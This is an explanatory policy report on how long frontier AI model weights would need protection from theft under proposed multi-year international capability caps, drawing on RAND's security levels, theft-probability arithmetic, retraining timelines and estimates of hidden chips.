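# How long frontier AI model weights must stay secret under a multi-year capability cap

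## What a multi-year cap is, and what keeping weights secret for its length means

A capability cap is an agreed limit on how capable AI systems may become, or on how much computing power developers may use to train them. Governments would keep it in place for a set time or until certain conditions are met. No such cap is in force as of October 2026. Several groups have drafted one, mostly out of concern that people could lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. The caps they propose would last from five years to several decades.

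A cap limits what developers may build next. Existing models, and new ones built up to the cap, keep running in data centres, and each is a file of weights that someone could copy. A cap therefore creates a secrecy problem, and how hard it is to solve depends a great deal on how long the weights must stay secret.

### Weights, and what a thief still needs

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model works well. The American research organisation RAND, in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, singled out the weights for protection because they embody everything expensive about a model: the chips, the data and the developers' techniques. Anyone reproducing a model from scratch has to assemble all of these inputs again. When the report was published, reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200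 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and chips to run it on. The architecture is the layout of calculations that use the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so using a stolen model a little is cheap, but using it at the scale of a national research programme is not. Under a cap, the thief would probably have to rely on covert compute (AI chips hidden from the agreement's inspectors), which would limit how much work the stolen model could do.

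Thieves steal weights by copying them, so the owner's file stays where it was. The files can run to terabytes, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that copying them is trivial for anyone with unthrottled access. The owner finds out only by noticing the intruder or the outgoing data, and may notice neither. According to RAND, most "advanced persistent threats" (skilled intruders, often working for a state, who break into a network and stay there) go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Inspectors could therefore certify for years that a cap was holding while a second copy of the weights sat in another country.

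The owner also can't make leaked weights secret again. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. RAND notes that guarding the remaining copies has no value once a model is public. A state that stole weights would presumably keep them to itself, which is worse for the cap's inspectors because they would at least know about a public leak.

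The techniques that make training more efficient are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report, deals with these techniques. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. That algorithmic progress also weakens a cap, because it lets a rival train an equal model on fewer chips. The techniques are harder to guard than weights, since one researcher can pass on a good idea in a short conversation, while a weight file of several terabytes can be kept on a few closely watched servers.

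### Three designs for a cap

The most detailed design is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario usually called by its subtitle, Plan A. The nonprofit had published a darker forecast the year before, but it presents Plan A as a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the proposal as slowing everything down. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

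In the scenario, the two governments reach their agreement in 2029. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes how it works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he writes for himself. The governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones (the project thinks they could find 98.5%) and move them into data centres that each side may audit. From the early 2030s, companies train new models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate and time. In the mid-2030s, the ceiling stops rising at roughly the level of the best human experts and stays there while people and AI systems work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what it should.

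That pause ends around 2040, but it could last longer. Alexander also writes of spending the next ten years or so on alignment, which would extend the pause into the mid-2040s. Rodriguez and Cox report in an Effective Altruism Forum post that the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

Under Plan A, waiting much longer than necessary carries risks. Arms-control deals weaken over time. Alexander mentions New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, which expired in 2026 after Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. The project estimates that a cheat with the missing 1.5% of chips could reach runaway AI improvement after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let a university laboratory train dangerous AI. Not everyone involved accepts this timetable. In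 the discussion under the announcement, the AI Futures Project says that its alternative Plan S, which one participant describes as an attempt to gain more than 25 years, "might even be better". A contributor from Lightcone, whose staff worked on the scenario, prefers heavy restrictions on the supply of chips and thinks these could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

It is less clear how the parties would decide to raise the ceiling or end the pause. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how to make chips visible to governments but contains no actual decision procedures.

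The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed stricter limits in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by its governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a ceiling on training compute, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside a monitored site. Because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, the draft also restricts some AI research. The halt would have no fixed end date and would last until developers can proceed safely,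 "potentially decades".

Some existing models were trained with more compute than that ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Their developers published the weights, so there is nothing left to steal. But companies also hold closed models above the ceiling. The agreement would let current AI stay in use but forbid anyone from training equivalent models at that scale, so the closed models' weights would become scarcer, and probably more tempting to steal, as soon as it took effect.

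In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July 2026, Finke considers how a compute ceiling like MIRI's should end. On Finke's reading, MIRI's exit conditions include an established consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with caution. Finke recommends a much shorter agreement of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. If they do agree, the limit would presumably rise in stages, since Finke envisages gradual increases rather than a single release.

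Any party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. Finke bases that figure on a hypothetical state outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories would have roughly that long to stay ahead. A state that had stolen the weights could skip the training run, though it would still need the data centre.

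All of this is still only a proposal. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Finke says efforts towards any such agreement are in very early stages, and reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted whether an international agreement was feasible.

### The protection period

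The protection period is how long a given model's weights must be kept from theft for the cap to work. It is specific to each model and can differ from the length of the treaty. The examples that follow are inferences from the proposals' dates, not claims made in the proposals.

Plan A's agreement lasts eleven years, from 2029 to 2040. A model trained at the 2031 ceiling is sensitive only until the ceiling has risen well above it, perhaps a year or two later, because by then both parties may lawfully build something better. But the best models of 2035 stay at the ceiling for the whole pause, so their protection period is about five years, or has no fixed end if the pause has none. Under the MIRI agreement, the protection period for a closed model above the line could begin on the day of signing and run for decades. Under Finke's, it would be five or seven years, unless a party leaves early.

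A model's protection period can also depend on who the thief is. In Plan A, China and the United States are both allowed to train up to the ceiling, so stealing a model from the other may not add much to what either can already do. But the theft would give the thief a copy outside the audited data centres, which it could modify and use as a starting point for a breakout (a secret or open advance past the cap). A country outside the agreement, or a criminal group, would gain the capability itself.

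Nobody can guarantee that model weights will stay secret for five years, so a useful requirement specifies the period, the attacker, and an acceptable chance that the attacker steals the weights within that period.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

For the attacker there is a common vocabulary. RAND's 2024 report sorts hostile operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the class definitions in full:

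| Class | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable hacker | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee with far fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
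| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people with varied skills and state support | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that these states care about most, which can draw on infrastructure and access that took decades to build. Stealing the weights of a model at an internationally agreed ceiling, which nobody may lawfully surpass, could plausibly be one of them. This is why discussions of caps keep returning to SL5, protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the most capable states. Reaching SL5 would take more than better software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who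 apply the scale to algorithmic secrets, expect the top two levels to reshape how an organisation works, and think some of the measures may be impossible without government help.

The scale doesn't include a time period, which matters for a multi-year cap. SL4, for example, means a system can "likely thwart" most operations of the matching class, but RAND attaches neither a percentage nor a number of years to the phrase. Its feasibility scores for each attack method apply to a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. The scores also reflect feasibility at the time of writing, which may change.

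Suppose, for illustration, that attackers make ten serious attempts on a set of weights each year, and that each has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance of theft is then about 10% in one year, 40% over five and 67% over eleven. Real attempts are surely not independent, since both attackers and defenders learn from failure. This arithmetic also leaves out that a long cap gives attackers time for slower operations. An OC5 operation takes years, so it might not finish before a secret that has to last six months is stale, but if the secret has to last a decade, the operation has time to fail and start again.

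People debating caps and theft therefore disagree about whether the weights must stay secret for the whole cap, for less time because a rival could train an equal model before the cap ends, or for longer than anyone can keep such a file secret.

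## The view that weights must stay secret for as long as the cap lasts

The simplest answer is that weights must stay secret for as long as the cap lasts. If governments agree to hold AI at some level until 2040, nobody should get hold of a model at that level before 2040. This is a much stricter requirement than an AI company faces today, because in a race a company only has to keep a model secret until something better, or something equal and free, replaces it. The argument for the longer period is that a cap changes this.

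### How quickly a stolen model loses its edge in a race

A thief who copies the world's best model today has the best model only until the next big release. Some months later, another developer publishes the weights of a model as good as the stolen one, and anyone can download it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured how long this second step takes, though it was not studying theft. In a May 2026 analysis, its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found that the best open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

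Edwards and Emberson compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. For each day, they took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because the index scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test favors the open models, and the average lag rises to six months if the open model's central estimate has to be strictly higher. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

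The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of public and private benchmarks, suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although technical faults at the companies that host open models may inflate the gap on private ones. Epoch AI also points out that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models, which an intruder in a company's network could presumably steal.

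Estimates for hacking skills are similar. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. Earlier open models had been six to ten months behind. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

Four months is therefore at the low end, and eight would be defensible. Both are much shorter than a cap of five years or more.

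### What changes when the frontier stops

Under a cap, no one can lawfully release a more capable model, so a copy of a frontier model's weights stolen in the first month of a five-year pause is still as good as the best lawful model in the last month.

Keeping weights secret throughout the cap only works if the cap also restricts developers behind the leaders. If the leading companies had to stop but anyone else could publish weights for models up to the capability ceiling, open models might catch up within months, and secrecy would then serve no purpose. The proposals mostly deal with this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Axios that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which sets out what governments would need to stop dangerous AI development, lists both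 limits on releasing open models and security for the weights.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI would stop most of the followers at the training stage. Epoch AI estimates that the open models Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took between 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, several times the draft's limit of 10^24. The developers who now close the gap in a few months could not lawfully have trained the models that closed it. (Better algorithms would eventually let them do it with less compute, which is the main argument for a shorter protection period.)

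A stolen model might even become more useful as a cap goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on whether a verified pause leaves enough time to respond to cheating, argues that the stock of computing power keeps growing while both sides comply, so a secret advance reaches the "frozen frontier" sooner even though the gap in capability hasn't changed. The paper also argues that there is less time to respond to a secret advance when the rival starts at the same capability. Neither argument is about theft, but both seem to apply to it. A theft would immediately turn a follower into a rival at the same capability, and if the thief could divert some of the new chips, the stolen weights would be more useful in the fifth year than in the first.

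*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* points out that governments would also struggle to stop people from using leaked weights. Plan A's designers don't think a leak would necessarily be fatal, but they expect to need weight security once models match top human experts, which is when their long pause begins.

The cited authors argue that frontier capabilities would stop advancing under a cap, that equally capable rivals leave less warning time, and that leaked weights are very hard to contain. Together, these claims imply that the weights must stay secret for the whole cap, though this is an inference from combining them. It seems right if the cap stops everyone else from reaching the ceiling.

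### How low the theft rate has to be

How much harder is it to keep a secret for eleven years than for four months? Suppose the theft rate, r, is constant. Divide a period of T years into n short intervals. The chance of a theft in any one interval is about rT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rT/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

exp(−rT).

For a 90% chance of no theft, rT can be at most −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, so the highest acceptable theft rate is about 0.105/T. The 90% is only an illustration. A government that feared extinction might want 99%, which would make the acceptable rate about ten times lower.

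| Protection period | Example | Highest theft rate per year for a 90% chance | Average wait for a theft at that rate | Highest theft rate per year for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Open models' lag in today's race | 0.32 | 3 years | 0.030 |
| 2 years | A model at an early Plan A ceiling | 0.053 | 19 years | 0.0050 |
| 5 years | Finke's agreement, or Plan A's pause | 0.021 | 47 years | 0.0020 |
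| 11 years | The whole of Plan A's agreement | 0.0096 | 104 years | 0.00091 |
| 30 years | A halt lasting decades | 0.0035 | 285 years | 0.00034 |

The eleven-year standard requires weights to stay secret 33 times as long as the four-month one does. If the lag in a race is eight months rather than four, the eleven-year standard is still about 16 times as long.

If neither its security nor its attackers improve, a company that just meets the four-month standard when a cap begins has about a 21% chance of keeping its weights secret for five years and a 3% chance of keeping them secret for eleven. Security that was adequate during a race could therefore be far too weak for a multi-year cap.

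The rates in the table also have to cover all models at the ceiling combined, because a thief needs only one of them. If five companies hold equally good models and face independent risks, each company's share of the rate allowed for a five-year cap is about 0.004 a year. A cap that lets many companies reach the same ceiling gives thieves more targets of equal value than a race does, because in a race one or two models are usually worth more than the rest.

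### When nobody knows the theft rate

Nobody knows the theft rate for a set of weights. If governments think it is equally likely to be 1% or 20% a year, the chance of no theft in ten years is about 52%, the average of the chances at the two rates. Putting the average rate of 10.5% into the formula gives 35%, which is too low.

Suppose there are 100 caps, half with good security and half with leaky security. After ten years, about 45 of the 50 well-guarded caps still have their secret, and so do about 7 of the 50 leaky ones, for a total of 52. The average rate gives too low a figure because it assumes that all 100 caps go on facing a 10.5% risk each year. Most of the leaky ones fail early, so the caps still intact in later years are mostly the well-guarded ones. Whenever the theft rate is fixed but unknown, the chance of survival is always higher than the average rate implies.

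Over four months the two methods give almost the same answer, about 97%, so knowing the average rate is enough for a short protection period. The answer for a long period depends mostly on the probability that the security is the good kind.

That is a harsh requirement. In this example, governments that want a 90% chance of keeping the weights secret for five years have to be at least 91% sure that they have the 1% kind of security. For ten years, they have to be more than 99% sure.

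Waiting may not make the owners that sure. If five years pass with no theft, the chance that the security is good rises from 50% to 72%, since leaky security would probably have failed by then. After ten years it is 87%. These figures assume the owners would notice a theft, but RAND's finding that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years suggests they often wouldn't. If the owners discover only one theft in ten, five years without a known theft raises the chance of good security from 50% to just 52% and leaves a 32% chance that somebody already has the weights.

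A record of no detected thefts is stronger evidence that the weights are still secret if the defenders actively look for thefts, for example by staging test intrusions and counting how many their monitors catch. Without some estimate of the detection rate, even five years without a detected theft is very weak evidence.

*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a post by a member of the AI Futures Project, says that the scenario's American-Chinese consortium quickly becomes confident in its protections and resumes training larger models in January 2030. The consortium could stay paused for longer if it were not yet confident, but the post calls it "somewhat loadbearing" for the plan that the parties can eventually agree on whether weight theft is possible. The example above suggests that they would have to base such an agreement mostly on inspecting and attacking the defences, because a few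 years' record could not provide enough confidence.

The theft rate may also change over time. If it does, rT in the formula is replaced with the sum of the risk over all the years. A rate that starts at 1% a year and doubles every two years gives an 87% chance of no theft over five years but only 28% over eleven. With a constant 1% rate, the eleven-year figure would be 90%. A slow decline in security therefore matters much more for long caps than for short ones. A cap could also lower the rate, because it would limit the AI systems that attackers can lawfully use and give defenders years to work on a target that isn't changing, but whether the rate would rise or fall overall is an empirical question.

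### A ceiling that rises in steps

The reasoning so far applies to a fixed cap. Under Plan A, the cap rises for several years before the long pause, and each rise makes the older models less sensitive.

Suppose the two governments raise the ceiling at the start of each year from 2031 to 2035 and then hold it until the start of 2040. The models of 2031 to 2034 then need protection for one year each, and the 2035 model for five. Counting one model per year, that is nine model-years of protection, compared with 35 if governments guarded every model until 2040.

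It would therefore make sense to save the most expensive security for the models that will be at the capability cap during the pause. But relying on this has a few problems.

A small rise in the cap may not be enough to end the need for secrecy, because a thief outside the agreement, or one with a secret project, can still use a model that is slightly behind. Suppose a stolen model stops mattering once lawful models have moved ahead by four months of progress at today's racing speed. If the cap rises at a quarter of that speed, this takes 16 months, and at a tenth of the speed it takes 40 months. For a 90% chance of no theft during the period, the highest acceptable theft rates are then about 0.08 and 0.03 a year. The protection period is the lag in a race divided by the cap's speed relative to the race, so it grows without limit as the cap slows to a stop.

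Models just below the ceiling may also need long protection. In the example, a stolen 2034 model is one step behind the best lawful model in 2035, and still one step behind in 2039, because lawful models haven't advanced. Its protection period ends in 2035 only if being one step behind greatly limits what a secret project could do with it. If the last few steps are small, governments should treat the 2033 and 2034 models almost like the 2035 model.

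The people guarding a model can't be sure that the cap will rise again. If talks stall in 2032, that year's model stays at the ceiling for an unknown time, protected by security that its owner chose for a single year. Better security installed later doesn't help if someone has already taken a copy. A cautious government would protect each new ceiling model as though the cap might stop rising there, which gives up much of the saving from securing each model for only a year.

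Under a fixed ceiling, weights would have to stay secret for as long as the ceiling lasted. The halt in the MIRI draft has no end date, so the security requirement couldn't have one either. The requirement would have to either set an acceptable theft rate for an assumed duration, such as 30 years, or be reviewed as the halt went on.

### Whether the duty ends with the cap

A cap can end because it has succeeded or because it has collapsed, and the weights matter differently in each case.

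If it succeeds, lawful AI soon overtakes the old ceiling and a stolen copy of a 2035 model loses most of its military and commercial value. Even then, it may be less clear when secrecy can end than the treaty's date suggests. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that after Plan A's governments hand some powers to trusted AI systems in 2040, those systems should still wait until 2100 to build superintelligence if they say they need that long. By then, trusted AI systems might be able to stop a thief from using a stolen model, but there would still be a reason to guard the old weights.

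A collapse of the cap is worse, because if the parties return to racing, a country that secretly holds the other side's best model starts level with that side, or ahead if it has spent years adapting the copy. The weights are then most valuable on the day the cap ends, and they stay sensitive for some months until new models replace them. In this case, the weights must stay secret for the length of the cap plus those months.

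A theft could also cause the collapse. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project building superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of leaving the agreement and building it themselves. Knowing or suspecting that someone had stolen the ceiling model would push them towards leaving.

A theft very late in a successful cap may do little harm, because the thief needs time to achieve a breakout with the stolen model. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power makes runaway AI improvement six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If a leading project could do it in three months with all its chips, a thief with a tenth as many would need about a year and a half, so someone who stole the weights in the last year of a cap would not finish before it ended. The weights would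 then need protection for a year or two less than the full cap, which helps a five-year cap much more than a thirty-year one. This relies on the cap ending well and on the thief having few chips, so it would be unwise to plan around it.

All of this concerns a model's value compared with other models, but some skills are dangerous regardless of what other models can do. A model that can help someone design a pathogen can still do so after better models appear, and those better models protect people only if someone uses them to build defences. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in 2026, report that researchers have found ways to improve open models and adapt them for harmful uses in biology and hacking with limited computing power. The same methods would presumably work on stolen weights.

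For such models the duty could outlast the cap. How long it lasts depends on how fast defences improve, which probably differs between fields. Epoch AI researchers reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes that had not yet shipped to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Those attacks stop working once users have the update. Defenders can also use models at the ceiling to find and repair other weaknesses, so a stolen model's hacking skills should become somewhat less useful during a cap. Vaccines, air filtration and stockpiles of protective equipment take longer to put in place, so skills relevant to biological weapons could stay dangerous for decades.

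If the cap has no end date, the survival probability exp(−rT) falls toward zero over time for any constant theft rate above zero. Governments would have to keep lowering the rate, build defences that make the skill harmless, or delete the weights. Deletion permanently removes the exposure if no copy has escaped. It is realistic for old models that newer ones have replaced, but not for models at the ceiling of a long pause, because everyone is still using them.

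## The view that secrecy matters only until a rival can train an equal model

Instead of stealing the weights of a capped model, a government could train an equal model on chips it has hidden from inspectors. Because algorithms improve, it would need fewer chips each year. Once it can train such a model, guarding the original weights no longer keeps the capability from it. On this view, the weights need protection only until then, even if the cap lasts another twenty years.

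People who hold this view can also argue that stealing a model gains little in the early years of a cap if inspectors have found nearly all the chips, because a thief would have few to run it on. Secrecy would then matter only in a middle period, when a rival has enough hidden chips to use a stolen model but too few to train an equal one. The argument about retraining is mostly sound, though the date when secrecy stops mattering varies enormously with who is cheating. The argument that a thief would have too few chips to benefit from a stolen model is much weaker.

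### How long retraining takes

Let C be the computing power that went into the capped model, c the covert compute a cheat can put into one training run, and g the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. After t years, an equal model takes C/g^t to train. The cheat can start once that has fallen to c, which happens when g^T = C/c. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

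T = ln(C/c) / ln(g).

Suppose C is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and c is 10^24, so the cheat has 500 times too little compute. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, T is ln 500 / ln 3, or about 5.7 years. The table gives T for other amounts of covert compute and other rates of progress. The chip counts assume that an Nvidia H100 runs at about 40% of its rated speed for a whole year, so the training run would add a year to each value of T.

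| Covert compute (FLOP) | H100s needed to supply it in a year | T at g = 1.5 | T at g = 3 | T at g = 6 | T at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 | 15.3 years | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^25 | 800 | 9.6 years | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.0 year |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 4.0 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.4 years |
| 5 × 10^26 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from estimates of historical progress that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. It is close to the halving every eight months mentioned earlier, which is equivalent to a factor of 2.8 a year. The other rates are illustrative. A rate of 1.5 might describe a cap that also suppresses most research. A rate of 6 means progress about 60% faster than the historical pace, and a rate of 60 means progress at almost four times that pace, which might happen if AI systems did most of the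 research.

T is probably too short in one respect. A cheat also needs training data, engineers who know the improved methods, and compute for experiments and failed runs, none of which is in the formula.

### Banning research lengthens the protection period

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI affects all three quantities. Existing AI would stay in use, so C can be the compute used to train the best closed model on the day of signing. The 10^24 FLOP ceiling on training runs and the 16-chip limit on unmonitored hardware keep c low, and the restrictions on research are meant to keep g low.

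The first row of the table therefore also shows the largest run that the draft would allow with approval. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a country could match the old frontier model in about six years without hiding any chips. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the threshold to become more capable, potentially much more, before the agreement takes effect. The draft lets the parties change the thresholds later, but lowering them would also mean monitoring much smaller groups of chips. To give the same assurance at threefold annual progress, the 16-chip allowance would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues think ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

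That steady improvement is one of their three reasons for banning research. The second is the risk of sudden discoveries. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. The third is that someone might find a way to build AI with far less compute than current methods need, and then limits on training runs would achieve little.

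The research ban would cover a narrow set of work on general AI and on anything that makes the agreement harder to verify. Specialised uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that approved training runs use only methods on an agreed list, because an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research.

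If all this cut g from 3 to 1.5, T would rise from 5.7 years to 15.3, so a government that suppresses research would have to guard its weights nearly three times as long. This isn't an argument against the ban, since without it the rival would get the capability in under six years anyway. But a cap with a research ban needs better weight security than one without.

The longer period would also be easier to cut short. A discovery as large as the transformer takes 1.8 years off T when g is 3, but almost five years off when g is 1.5, because it replaces more years of progress when progress is slow. Research ideas leaked to a covert project would also shorten T, because g includes all the progress that project can use, whoever made it.

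Plan A instead makes research public and slows progress mainly by controlling chips. The AI Futures Project describes how this could go wrong in an episode set in 2031, when a Chinese company gets promising results with models that keep learning on the job. Because the results are public, companies everywhere see them at once, and the scenario calls the breakthrough a "huge gift" to any covert project. The two presidents bargain and shout at each other before agreeing to ban the technique, by which time the covert projects have presumably read about it.

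### How many chips a state could hide

Eighty H100s would cost about $2.5 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. A company or a well-funded criminal group could afford that, and a state could hide far more.

According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI computing power, so the total would be around two million. If the Chinese government hid 1.5% of that, the share that Plan A's designers think inspectors would miss, it would have about 30,000 H100-equivalents. On the table's assumptions, those chips could train the 5 × 10^26 model in about 16 months, even without algorithmic progress.

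The 1.5% figure may be optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, inspectors would find the rest because giant data centres are hard to hide and records of who bought chips from companies like Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the others. Those records are likely to be false for smuggled chips. But many smuggled chips may now be in large data centres that inspectors would find anyway. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large sites that countries could declare.

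Plan A estimates that a cheat with the hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI improvement that gives it a decisive advantage. Training a model equal to the lawful ones is much easier. If the declared side put all its chips into one training run and the cheat had 1.5% of the total, C/c would be about 66, and T would be 3.8 years at g = 3 and 10.3 years at g = 1.5. If the best lawful model used only a tenth of the declared chips, as it might with several companies competing, T would be 1.7 years at g = 3 and 4.6 years at g = 1.5. These are inferences from the 1.5% figure, and the real ratio would change as the declared stock grew, but they suggest that a covert project could match the capped model long before it could gain a decisive advantage.

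The models of the 2030s would also be much larger. A rival with 30,000 hidden chips would face the factor of 500 in the first row of the table only if the capped model took almost 2 × 10^29 FLOP to train, around 400 times as much as the example. A model of roughly that size is possible under Plan A, which lets companies raise capability mainly by using more compute. If the rival is a state and the model is the size of today's, secrecy delays the rival by perhaps a year or so.

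### What happens when computing power keeps growing

The formula holds covert compute fixed. If covert compute grows by a factor of h each year, T becomes ln(C/c) / (ln(g) + ln(h)). If g is 3 and covert compute doubles every six months, so that h is 4, T in the first row of the table falls from 5.7 years to 2.5.

The economist Li Gan studies a related effect in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In his model, a country that is behind secretly resumes its national AI programme during a mutual pause, and the question is how soon it matches the leader's paused model. Its progress each month has two parts:

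progress = its own research + δ × (the gap between the two countries).

The second term is the spread of ideas from the leader. In the main example, δ is 10.6% a month, and ideas from the leader supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. When the leader pauses, the gap closes, so the follower has less left to learn and relies more on its own slower research. This is why a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up.

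The model also assumes that total compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause therefore catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.74 months.

To estimate how long both governments would keep to the agreement, Gan gives each outcome a value for each country. Compliance by both sides is worth 2.5, a breakout that the other side doesn't answer is worth 3.2, and the race that follows if the other side catches the breakout in time is worth 1. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%, because the average payoff from cheating is then also 2.5. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to catch a breakout, so keeping the chance at 32% requires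 more intensive and expensive monitoring, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from avoiding a race.

In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9 of the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start.

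These dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The useful finding, that catch-up time falls during a pause, doesn't depend on those values, but it does assume that compute keeps growing. A cap could prevent that growth by limiting chip production.

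The model also covers the spread of ideas but not stolen weights, so it applies to theft only indirectly. Theft closes the gap at once, so the nearest case in *Agreements Have a Clock* is a pause between two countries with equal models and equal compute. How long cooperation lasts then depends on how large a lead a cheater needs for it to be decisive. If it needs the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, the agreement can't start at all. A real thief would probably have less compute than its victim, so these figures are at the pessimistic end.

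The follower may gain little from catching up, though. Once it is level with the leader, it has nobody left to learn from, and in the main example its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, less than four months after restarting.

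### What a thief can do with a few chips

A thief can use stolen weights without many chips, because running a model takes much less compute than training it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text, and generating a token takes about two per weight. A hypothetical model with two trillion weights, trained on about 42 trillion tokens, would take roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train but only 4 × 10^12 for each token it generates. The 10^24 FLOP in the first row of the table, a five-hundredth of the training compute, would generate 250 billion tokens, enough to keep about 800 copies of the model running at ten tokens a second for a year.

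In practice the thief could run fewer copies, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training. But the 16 H100s that anyone could keep unmonitored under MIRI's draft might still run about a hundred. This model would fit in their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes, since it would take up about 1,000 if the thief compressed each weight to half a byte.

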